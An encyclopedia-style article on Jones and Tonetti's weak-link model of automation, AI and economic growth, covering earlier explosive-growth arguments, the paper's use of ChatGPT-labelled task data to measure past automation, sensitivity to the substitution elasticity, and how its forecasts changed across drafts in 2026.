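# Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model of automation, AI and economic growth

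## The case for explosive growth and the bottleneck objection before the paper

Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford's business school, built the weak-link model to study how automation, including automation by AI, affects economic growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) claim that most past growth in US productivity came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. They also claim that AI will accelerate growth, but slowly, because the tasks that people still do hold back total output.

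The paper went through several drafts before Jones and Tonetti released it as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November 2026. Its subtitle, "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion", combines two ideas older than the paper.

### Tasks and weak links

A task-based model describes output as the result of many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. On a farm, the tasks might be tilling the soil and planting the seed. Automation means a machine takes over a task from a worker. How much this raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Enough of one task can replace the others if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

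Take an economy with only two tasks and σ = 1/2. The standard formula for combining them becomes

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

where Y is total output and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. With both amounts at 2, output is 1. Suppose a machine takes over the first task and raises Y₁ tenfold, to 20. Output goes up to about 1.8. Even if Y₁ becomes infinite, output is only 2, and from then on it grows exactly as fast as the second task does. Moving workers helps somewhat: if the people who used to do the first task are just as good at the second, they double Y₂ to 4, and output rises to 4. That gain comes once.

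The second task in this example is a weak link, an essential task whose scarcity limits the total. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product needs many steps, and a botched step lowers the value of the other workers' work. Nobody can do a step better than perfectly, so doing one step well cannot make up for failing at another.

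Jones applies the idea to computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds an example from research: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. These examples make it plausible that σ is below 1, but they don't establish how far below. Jones and Tonetti use their historical data to address that question.

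In 1967, William Baumol noticed a related pattern across whole sectors. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, perhaps including many services, tend to grow. As food gets cheaper, for example, people buy only a little more of it and spend more of their money on other things. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), co-written by Charles Jones, applied it to AI and suggested that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

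### How growth could explode

The argument for explosive growth starts from the fact that a society can use its output to build more machines but can't use it to add workers in the same way. If machines could do all the work, the size of the workforce would no longer limit output. Some output would go into building more machines, which would produce more output, and some would go into research that made each machine better.

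Aghion, Jones and Jones worked through two versions of this. In the first, machines do every task in producing goods, so output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. Output then grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. As A rises, the growth rate rises without limit, although output stays finite at every date.

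The second version automates research, with or without automating goods production. It changes the idea production function, the equation for how research effort and existing ideas produce new ideas. When machines are the only researchers, new ideas arrive at the rate K × A^φ, where φ measures how much existing ideas help produce new ones. If φ is positive, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is explosive growth in the strict sense.

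Replacing K with A gives a simpler equation that behaves the same way, in which the growth rate of technology equals A^φ. If growth starts at 2% a year and φ is 1, technology doubles in 25 years, again in the next 12.5 and again in the 6.25 after that, and it reaches infinity in year 50. The infinity means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equations stops it, and nobody expects a real economy to get that far.

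With σ below 1, both versions need machines to do all the tasks. Aghion and colleagues found much tamer results for partial automation:

- If machines take over some research tasks, once, and people keep the rest, the economy ends up richer but its long-run growth rate does not change, as long as φ is below 1.
- If a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks passes to machines every year, long-run growth is higher, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. It does not explode.
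- If the same thing happens in the production of goods, and nothing else improves, growth settles at a steady rate. In their simulation the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, and yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

These results depend heavily on σ. When σ is above 1, human researchers are not a necessary input, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without automation. When it is exactly 1, growth can explode while automation is still incomplete. The results also depend on the pace of automation, which the three economists assumed. They wrote that they did not know how research effort turns into automation, so the paper describes possibilities rather than making a forecast.

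### The optimistic models of 2021 to 2025

The position Jones and Tonetti respond to developed in the years after that. The texts described here all came before their paper. They use "explosive growth" more loosely, to mean growth in world output of more than 30% a year, which is finite but about ten times the recent rate.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, drew on long-run history. For most of the past, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up. This feedback loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson argued that AI workers could restore it, and judged growth above 30% a year plausible by 2100.

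Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the objections in more detail in their 2023 paper *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. One of the three drivers of growth they identify is Davidson's loop. Once output can buy labor in the form of AI, the economy has increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate. They calculate that, even with published estimates of how fast ideas are getting harder to find, the loop produces accelerating growth if doubling all of these inputs multiplies output by at least about 1.6. The usual assumption is that output doubles.

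Explosive growth could also happen without any new ideas, because an AI workforce could expand very quickly. If a fifth of output is invested and depreciation is small, their equations give 30% growth once the hardware for one human-equivalent AI costs less than about $15,000. The result is sensitive to how much computation a human brain performs. They concede that on the higher estimates, growth that fast looked unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

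The last driver is a one-time jump in output from rapid automation, and this is where they confront bottlenecks. Suppose machines can supply unlimited amounts of every task except a fraction f, and all workers move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). For the two-task economy above, with f and σ both at 1/2, the factor is 4, as before. Erdil and Besiroglu's results for other values are much larger:

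| Share of tasks left to people (f) | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million | 36,000 | 89 |
| 10% | 1 million | 3,200 | 32 |
| 25% | 4,100 | 128 | 8 |

Even the bottom right corner, which they consider pessimistic, is an eightfold increase. So the bottleneck from weak links can be quite strong and still allow a few years of extraordinary growth if automation happens quickly.

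Erdil and Besiroglu give several reasons to discount these numbers. Unlimited machine output is an approximation, since total output can rise at most tenfold if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task. They also have no good evidence on f, and they consider this driver less robust than the other two. Their plausible range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labor in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti point out that this is a different quantity from the elasticity between tasks once firms can respond to wages by automating.

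The jump also matters less if it takes a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that slow automation could prevent 30% growth, and call this one of the more compelling objections. But they estimate, from forecasts of the computing power AI needs, that going from the first noticeable economic effects to full automation would take 30 to 40 years at most. They also argue that growth would be concentrated near the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks.

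The second answer depends on an assumption about how quickly machines take over tasks. Suppose σ is 1/2 and machines take over 1% of *today's* tasks every year. By the formula above, automation adds about 2% to growth at first, 4% when half the tasks are left and 20% when a tenth are left. Now suppose that machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks every year, as in the steady-growth case of Aghion and colleagues. Automation then adds 2% a year forever. The weak-link formula is the same in both cases, and the disagreement is about how quickly the last tasks are automated. Jones also thinks that growth won't really accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone, but he takes this as a reason to expect the large gains late. Erdil and Besiroglu base their timetable on projections of computing needs and do not measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past.

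They rate nine objections, including regulation, physical limits and people's preference for human services, and give none more than about a one-in-three chance of blocking 30% growth. In the latest version, they conclude that if AI that can replace people in most or all tasks arrives this century, such growth is "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability of 33% to 66%. They call any probability below 20% unreasonably low, but also say that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

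The research group Epoch AI then built bottlenecks into a simulation. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an economy that invests in computing power and AI research, uses them to automate tasks, and reinvests part of the proceeds. Labor tasks are complements, with a default σ of about 0.61, taken from the same capital-and-labor studies. By default, workers move freely out of automated tasks, which weakens the bottleneck, but users can switch this movement off. Only labor tasks are weak links to one another, however. The model combines their total with buildings and equipment at an elasticity of 1, so more physical capital can always partly make up for scarce labor.

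When Epoch AI announced the model in March 2025, it reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year during the period of automation. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) wrote in *AI and explosive growth redux*, on Epoch's site, that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and that growth above 30% requires automating close to 50–70% of tasks. They had expected weak links to slow growth more. They then added three frictions to the model at once: research whose benefits leak to competitors, investors unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth at 40% automation was still 12% a year.

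So little automation can raise growth so much mostly because it happens fast. With σ at 0.61, going from no automation to 30% multiplies the effective supply of labor by at most about 2.5, even if machines do the automated tasks in unlimited amounts. Five years of 20% growth would use up that gain. The Epoch result therefore describes a quick transition, and growth stays high only if machines keep taking over more tasks at a similar pace.

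Potlogea and Ho call the model's default path, with growth of 23% in 2027, far too aggressive to be plausible. The simulations also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho could not explain why actual investment was so much smaller. On the other hand, the model omits some things that would raise growth, such as AI-driven progress in general research, the channel that produces infinite output in the work of Aghion and colleagues. Overall, Potlogea and Ho are moderately optimistic. They find it hard to justify near-certainty in either direction, and are especially puzzled by economists who are confident that 30% growth will not happen.

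## How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, and then work out how much of the country's productivity growth depended on this automation. The figures below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless another date is given.

Jones and Tonetti explain the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that more capital and labor do not account for. TFP growth in the US private business sector averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Output grew faster because the sector also added machines and workers.

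### Why the switch itself adds nothing

In the model, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task. If K units of capital and L units of labor work on a task, they produce

ψₖK + ψₗL

of it, where ψₖ and ψₗ are the task productivities of capital and labor, meaning how much of the task one unit of each can produce. The tasks then combine into total output with σ below 1, which makes each of them a weak link. A robot can fully replace a welder, in other words, but no amount of welding can replace painting.

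For each task, firms use a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and finishes 10 welds in that time, so each weld costs $3. A robot that rents for $30 an hour but finishes only 8 welds costs $3.75 per weld, so the firm uses the worker. Once robots improve enough to finish 10 welds an hour, the firm switches. The switch itself doesn't change productivity, because a weld costs $3 either way. But if the robot keeps improving by 5% a year while workers stay the same, ten years later it finishes about 16 welds an hour, and a weld costs $1.84.

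Jones and Tonetti prove that the same holds for the whole economy. Automation spreads machines over more tasks, so each task gets fewer machines, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks, so each of those gets more workers. At the moment a task switches from workers to machines, the loss and the gain cancel exactly. They point out that one answer to how much growth comes from automation is therefore zero. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies, which contribute very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, but nearly everything if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

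The cancellation holds only if change is smooth. If a machine that does a task at half the worker's cost suddenly appears, switching to it immediately raises productivity. The accounting assumes that such jumps did not matter much between 1950 and 2023.

### The key equation

Automation matters for growth because it gives more tasks to whichever input improves faster. Jones and Tonetti write this as

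TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (growth of capital's task productivity − growth of labor's)

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from anything that raises productivity on all tasks at once, such as better products or less waste. The difference in brackets is how much faster machines improve than people do. This advantage applies only to the tasks that machines do, so it is multiplied by the capital share, which is those tasks' share of total costs. With a capital share of 35% and a difference of 4 percentage points, machines would add 1.4 percentage points to growth.

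Official statistics provide TFP growth and the capital share, but not baseline growth or the gap, so Jones and Tonetti need a second equation. They get it from the movement of workers between tasks. When machines take over some tasks, workers move to the rest, and having more labor on each remaining weak link raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at any task. If machines take over a fraction x of people's remaining tasks each year, and those tasks are typical, this effect adds x/(1 − σ) a year. In the earlier example, with x at 1% and σ at 1/2, it added 2% a year.

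They subtract it from the growth of labor-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for changes in labor's share of income:

baseline growth ≤ growth of labor-augmenting productivity − x/(1 − σ)

The formula has an inequality sign because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labor as the average task still left to people. If they use more, automation frees more workers than the formula accounts for, and baseline growth is lower than the formula's value. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on baseline growth, and the key equation then gives a lower bound on the gap.

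Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution worked on human walking and vision for millions of years, but not on chess. Since every task in the model is essential, a task that people do badly takes up a lot of labor. If machines are good at those tasks, they will take over the ones that use a lot of labor first. This argument is plausible, but it rests on a general tendency. Jones and Tonetti say that future research could test the assumption, but they don't check it against records of which tasks machines took over and how many people had been doing them. If machines mostly started with minor tasks, neither the ceiling nor the floor would hold.

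### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency publishes x, the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of it "heroic". They considered hiring research assistants to study the history of each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them.

For each sector, Deep Research first listed tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. The paper describes lists of 150 tasks, though the printed instructions for car making specify 100. The instructions require it to include work that machines now do entirely, such as painting car bodies, and to use empirical sources on the industry rather than growth theory. Deep Research then estimated what percentage of each task machines had done every ten years from 1957 to 2017. The automated share is the unweighted average over all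 tasks. The instructions for car making also direct it to consider what fraction of *farms* had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

By this measure, machines did 33% of the private business sector's tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. The rate was highest in computer and electronics manufacturing, at 4.2%.

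The average depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the list has forty entries for the assembly line and one for management, mechanizing the assembly line changes the average a great deal. Jones and Tonetti argue that equal weights are correct in their model because the productivity terms already account for each task's importance, but this does not determine how to divide work into tasks.

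The lists also leave out work that did not exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, just as a GPS-guided tractor is a new way of tilling the soil. If new kinds of work instead add to the tasks people do, the lists overstate how much the range of human tasks has shrunk.

### How weak the links are

The accounting also requires a value for σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They base an upper limit on studies of how easily capital replaces labor in the whole economy, because replacement is easier there than between single tasks. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and two newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates rule out high values of σ, but they are as consistent with 0.1 as with 0.3.

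Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily make up for other inputs, firms would have responded to cheaper computers by spending a larger share of their money on them. Instead, the price fell so far that the share shrank even as the quantity grew enormously, as expected if σ is below 1. This evidence supports weak links without relying on ChatGPT, but it does not show how far below 1 the elasticity is.

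Official statistics also suggest that a good deal of automation took place, though they can't confirm the figure of 1.7% a year. Capital-augmenting productivity, the counterpart of the labor measure above, fell by 1.0% a year in private business. The economist Alwyn Young had already found such a decline in 2025, using a different measure of output. In the task-based model, capital-augmenting productivity falls because automation spreads the available machines over more tasks, which is a more plausible explanation than machines getting worse.

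### What the accounting finds

In private business, labor-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3% a year. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the concentration of workers on fewer tasks contributes 1.7/0.7 ≈ 2.4 points, so baseline growth was at most −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2%, which leaves at least 1.3 points attributable to machines. Dividing by the capital share of 35% gives a gap of about 3.7 points a year, or 3.6 with Jones and Tonetti's unrounded numbers.

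If baseline growth was about zero, people hardly got better at individual tasks in 73 years, unless something else was lowering productivity. Jones and Tonetti find this less surprising than it sounds. The official TFP figures already exclude gains from education, and without a computer, a college graduate today is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one was in 1950.

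| Sector and starting year | TFP growth (% a year) | Baseline growth, at most (% a year) | Gap, at least (points a year) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Computers, 1987 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 20% |

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which machines take over no more tasks after the starting year, but machines, people and everything else still improve at their historical rates. The tasks that machines already did become ever cheaper and, because the other tasks are weak links, shrink as a share of total costs. In private business, the capital share in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of the actual 42%. Machines would have kept improving quickly, but at tasks that made up little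 of total costs, so TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point lower, a loss of 87% (calculated from unrounded figures).

So past growth needed both better machines and a steady supply of new tasks for them. The exact percentage is less reliable, because it assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly even with no new tasks to use them on. Jones and Tonetti concede that research would presumably have shifted.

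The sectors differ a lot, partly because the private business figure covers more than twice as many years as those for cars and computers. Productivity grew by far the fastest in computers, but the method attributes a smaller share of that growth to newly automated tasks than it does in the other sectors. Up to 9.0 of the computer sector's 12.8 points of growth belong to the baseline, which includes improvements in the product itself, and chips improved enormously.

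### How much depends on the inputs

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation with other values of σ, and with an automation rate half as high as ChatGPT's. These are the results for private business:

| Inputs | Baseline growth, at most | Gap, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (March baseline) | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
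| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

A loss of 134% means that without new automation, productivity would have fallen. The baseline growth in that row, −0.9% a year for 73 years, is hard to believe because it implies that people's ability at their tasks and all general improvements combined declined by almost half. So either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

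The automation rate is the bigger problem. When it is half as high, the concentration of workers explains only 1.2 of the 2.3 points, and baseline growth can be as high as 1.1%. That would leave only 0.1 points of TFP growth to attribute to machines. Jones and Tonetti don't report a result for the freezing experiment in this case, but with so small a gap, the guaranteed loss could be at most a few percent.

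ChatGPT's answers would not have to be far off for the true automation rate to be half the estimated one. If machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, halving the rate means they did about 64% in 2023 instead of 81%. It is hard to say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth for a list of tasks meant to represent the entire private business sector.

A floor of 0.1 points is only a lower bound. The gap could still be large if machines took over tasks that used far more labor than average, but the method could no longer show this. Only x/(1 − σ) matters here, and it has to exceed about 1.1% a year (2.3 minus 1.2) before the method shows any advantage for machines. Its March value is 2.4%, so the finding holds under moderate errors in the labels but not under an error of a factor of two.

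In a disclaimer to their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Their slides from the same month list Google's Gemini as a robustness check, and in March they still planned to repeat the exercise many times and calculate margins of error. Repetition would show how much the answers vary by chance, but it would not expose a mistake common to all the runs. Such a mistake could arise if, for example, industrial histories cover new machines in detail but include little about the work that stayed the same. To find it, someone would have to compare a sample of the labels with records of how people did the work.

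### How the headline changed

Charles Jones's slides from October 2025 list the paper as "in progress" under the title "Past Automation and the Future of A.I." By January 2026 it had its present title and a baseline σ of 0.5. In that version, the gap in private business was 6.2 points, and freezing automation removed 134% of TFP growth. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti more cautiously attributed "more than 50%" of historical growth to automation, and put the loss from freezing it at 40% to 70% in the typical sector.

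In the abstract Jones and Tonetti circulated in February, machines improved "at least 5pp" a year faster than people's improvement and general improvement combined. The March abstract compares machines with people alone and gives a gap of 3 percentage points or more. A student's summary of their 12 February talk at Princeton's Markus' Academy gives automation's share of past growth as "around half".

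The automation rate for private business is 1.7% in both the January and March versions of the paper, so the drop from 6.2 to 3.6 points came from the lower σ, not from new evidence on automation. Both versions cite the same meta-analysis, the January version for a median of around 0.5 and the March version for a mean of 0.3.

The paper was revised again after March, and Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to a version that was circulating by July. Jones began a leave from Stanford on 30 June to work for the AI company Anthropic, according to the author note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article.

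Jones and Tonetti released the November version as working paper 36050. The next day, Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quoted a result that the March version lacks: if tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times less productive, output at first falls by 68%. The standard formula for combining tasks gives that figure when σ is 0.2, so Jones and Tonetti may have lowered their baseline σ again. If the automation rate is unchanged, that would put the gap in private business at about 3 points a year.

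## What the model predicts for AI, from draft to draft

The value of σ matters even more for the forecasts than for the history. Jones and Tonetti show this with a calculation that needs no simulation. Suppose AI suddenly makes a group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks earn a share s of all income, Jones and Tonetti find that total output rises by a factor of

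(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula that combines tasks adds up a term for each one, and the term shrinks as the task becomes more abundant. If a task is in infinite supply, its term is zero, which leaves a fraction 1 − s of the original sum. An exponent on the sum then converts it to output. In the two-task economy from the beginning, where s and σ are both 1/2, output doubles.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US output, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume that cognitive work earns half of labor's two-thirds share of income.

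| Tasks AI does in unlimited amounts | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.9% | +2.0% | +6.2% |
| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Even unlimited software would hardly change GDP at any of these values of σ. The gain from unlimited cognitive work, however, is more than twelve times as large at σ = 0.75 as at σ = 0.3, and it grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

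How significant a 19% or 50% gain is depends on how long it takes. Over ten years, a 50% gain would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, tripling the usual rate, while a 19% gain would add less than 2. Jones and Tonetti made a similar point about the 50% figure in their January version, where σ was 0.5, but removed that point from the March version.

The formula also keeps every worker on the same tasks. If all cognitive workers moved to physical work and were as good at it as the people already doing it, labor on those tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3 and double at σ = 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu's much larger numbers and Jones and Tonetti's simulations both include this kind of movement.

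### How the simulated economy speeds up

In the simulations, machines improve gradually. Society invests a fifth of its output in new machines, spends another fixed fraction on research and consumes the rest. Research produces ideas according to the idea production function:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Here R is research spending, Q is the stock of existing ideas and q is a constant. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, based on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. With these values, research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year.

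Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. In the main March simulation, 1% more ideas raises people's productivity at every task by 0.5% and machines' productivity by about 4.1%. The difference is the historical gap of 3.6 points a year. As machines improve relative to people, firms use them for more tasks and output rises. Higher output funds more research, which improves machines further. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

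Research in this model uses ordinary output as its input, so automating the production of goods automates research to the same degree. The model has no separate research sector that AI could automate first.

Machines are better suited to some tasks than to others, and historical data tell Jones and Tonetti roughly how quickly the tasks get harder to automate. The data can't tell them how well machines will eventually do the last few tasks. They therefore simulate three possibilities:

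- **People always keep some tasks**, 3% of them in the simulation. Candidates include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Everything machines do becomes so abundant that only the human tasks limit output. Growth per person falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year, and workers end up with all the income.
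- **Machines take over every task by some date.** The capital share then reaches 100% and growth explodes.
- **The human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.** This is the baseline. The capital share settles at about 36%, and whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the flywheel.

### The March forecasts

Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model twice, which means that they choose its parameters to reproduce two different sets of measured facts.

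One calibration treats AI as a continuation of past automation and uses the 3.6-point gap from the private business sector. In it, growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year in 2020 to only 2.5% by 2075. The three possibilities for the last tasks produce almost identical paths for about 75 years, so no one could tell from the next few decades of growth statistics which of them is right.

Jones and Tonetti also write that income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. This doesn't fit well with their growth rates. If growth rises steadily from 2.0% in 2020 to 2.5% in 2075, income is about 7% above trend in 2060 and doesn't reach 13% until the 2070s. They may have attached the wrong year to the number, but the effect is small either way.

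Some of the acceleration comes from an assumption unrelated to AI. The historical accounting put baseline growth at −0.1% a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they say comes from introspection, so something else must be lowering productivity by 0.6% a year. In the simulation, this drag slowly fades to zero. Once it is gone, growth is 0.6 percentage points higher even if automation doesn't speed up, which is more than the entire increase in growth up to 2075. Jones and Tonetti don't say how quickly the drag fades or what would happen if it stayed, so it is unclear how much of this modest acceleration the flywheel produces.

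The other calibration treats AI as a break with the past. Machines throughout the economy improve as they did in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when income is 2.4 times its trend level. Growth becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The simulation has machines in general start to improve like computers in 2020, which did not happen, so its dates make more sense as durations. Growth reaches 10% about 20 years after the faster progress starts, and the explosion comes just under 40 years after that same start. Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them.

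### How close the past comes to an explosion

The feedback strength Φ measures how strongly growth feeds further growth. In the baseline case, where the capital share settles at a constant value s*, it is

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θₗ + θₖ × s*/(1 − s*))

The fraction in front is 1/3, because 1% more research spending eventually yields 1/3% more ideas. The bracket measures how much a 1% increase in ideas raises output per person, including the effect on people, θₗ, and the effect on machines, θₖ. The effect on machines has more weight when a larger share of income goes to machines. Extra output also pays for extra machines, which adds to that weight.

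The product of these two numbers says how much growth in output per person results from 1% growth in total output. Total output grows at the rate g + n, where g is growth per person and n is population growth. On a steady path, then, g = Φ(g + n), which gives

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

The private business calibration has Φ = 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, income per person eventually grows at 1% × 0.95/0.05 = 19% a year. So even this forecast, which is based on past patterns, ends in growth about ten times as fast as today's, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. The computer calibration has Φ = 2.06. When Φ is above 1, the formula has no positive solution, because each round of growth causes a larger one and growth explodes.

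A value of 0.95 is so close to 1 that small changes in the inputs would push it over:

| Change to the private business calibration | Φ | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19% a year |
| Gap of 3.9 points instead of 3.6 | 1.00 | explosive |
| Long-run capital share of 42% instead of 36% | 1.16 | explosive |
| Automation rate halved | 0.57 | 1.3% a year |

A capital share of 42% is plausible, because that was the US figure in 2023. The 36% comes from fitting the model to four years between 1950 and 2023, and the share was lower in the three earlier years. The last row uses Jones and Tonetti's approximation for Φ, which adds people's improvement to the effect of automation and divides by total output growth: (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3 ≈ 1. If ChatGPT's labels overstate the automation rate by a factor of two, the numerator falls from 2.9 to 1.7. The historical evidence is therefore not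 enough to tell whether past patterns lead to an explosion.

An economy just above the threshold (Φ = 1) and one just below it would look the same for generations. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until output becomes infinite, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate). With Φ at 1.05 and initial growth of 2%, that is 1,000 years. For the computer calibration, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes almost 40 because machines first have to take over enough of the remaining weak links.

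### How the forecasts changed

Articles and talks from 2026 quote quite different numbers from the model, depending on the draft.

| Draft and case | σ | Gap (points a year) | Φ | Growth at the start | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.40 | 1.4% | 2.4% in 2060 |
| March, past patterns | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 2.0% | 2.5% in 2075 |
| March, computers | 0.3 | 9.5 | 2.06 | 4.2% | 9.6% in 2040 |
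| May slides, computers | not stated | not stated | not stated | 4.7% | 13.0% in 2040 |

The January version had only one calibration, in which output is 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Jones's February slides give the same figures and continue to 2100, when income per person is almost two and a half times its trend level.

In the January simulation, growth more than doubles over the first 75 years, from 1.4% to about 4% a year. The student's summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk describes the result as explosive growth "with a 75-year delay", which could give the impression that nothing happens until then. The three possibilities for the last tasks take at least 75 years to look different from one another. Even if machines eventually take over everything, infinite income is roughly two centuries away.

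The January and March versions use the same equations, so the differences between them come from the calibration. Most importantly, the lower σ and the smaller gap that comes with it brought Φ below 1, so the baseline case no longer explodes. Starting growth rose from 1.4% to 2.0%, closer to the actual US trend. The drag on productivity fades in both versions, but it was 1.5 points a year in January, so its fading may have contributed even more to the acceleration in that version.

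The January draft also included an experiment that Jones and Tonetti replaced with the computer calibration in the March draft. They assumed that AI gives research productivity a one-time, permanent 25% increase, on top of the automation already in the model. Income after 20 years was then 22% above trend instead of 4%. They called the choice of 25% somewhat arbitrary, but the experiment shows that the small gains in the main forecast depend on the assumption that AI improves research no faster than earlier technologies did.

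The forecasts had changed again by the time Jones spoke at a Stanford reunion on 1 May. In the case that continues the past, his slides show growth only about 0.1 percentage points higher than in the March forecast. Growth rose considerably more in the computer case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaching 7.3% in 2030 and 13.0% in 2040. Income in that case is more than 23 times its trend by 2050, compared with about 7 times in the March forecast. Bayesian Investor found the same 13% growth figure in the draft circulating in July.

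The slides describe the same flywheel and the same three possibilities for the last tasks, so the faster growth probably comes from new parameter values as well, but Jones does not list them. The new name suggests faster improvement than the March numbers show. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, implies growth of about 35% a year. In the March computer calibration, machines start out improving by about 10% a year.

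σ seems to have kept falling. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates in his journal essay that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he now takes to be half of all inputs instead of a third. With s = 1/2, the formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2 and 35% when σ is 0.3. The figure that Neely quotes from the November working paper also fits a σ of 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so if Jones and Tonetti were already using 0.2 in May, they must have changed something else to make the computer case faster, such as the speed at which machines improve.

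Jones has not always updated his talks when the value of σ changed. The May slides still give the gain from unlimited software as 2%, equal to software's share of GDP. The gain equals that share only when σ is about 1/2, and at σ = 0.2 it would be 0.5%.

### Jones's essay and his move to Anthropic

In the essay "A.I. and Our Economic Future" (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026), Jones compares a future in which AI sharply accelerates growth with one in which AI is business as usual. He expects reality to fall somewhere in between.

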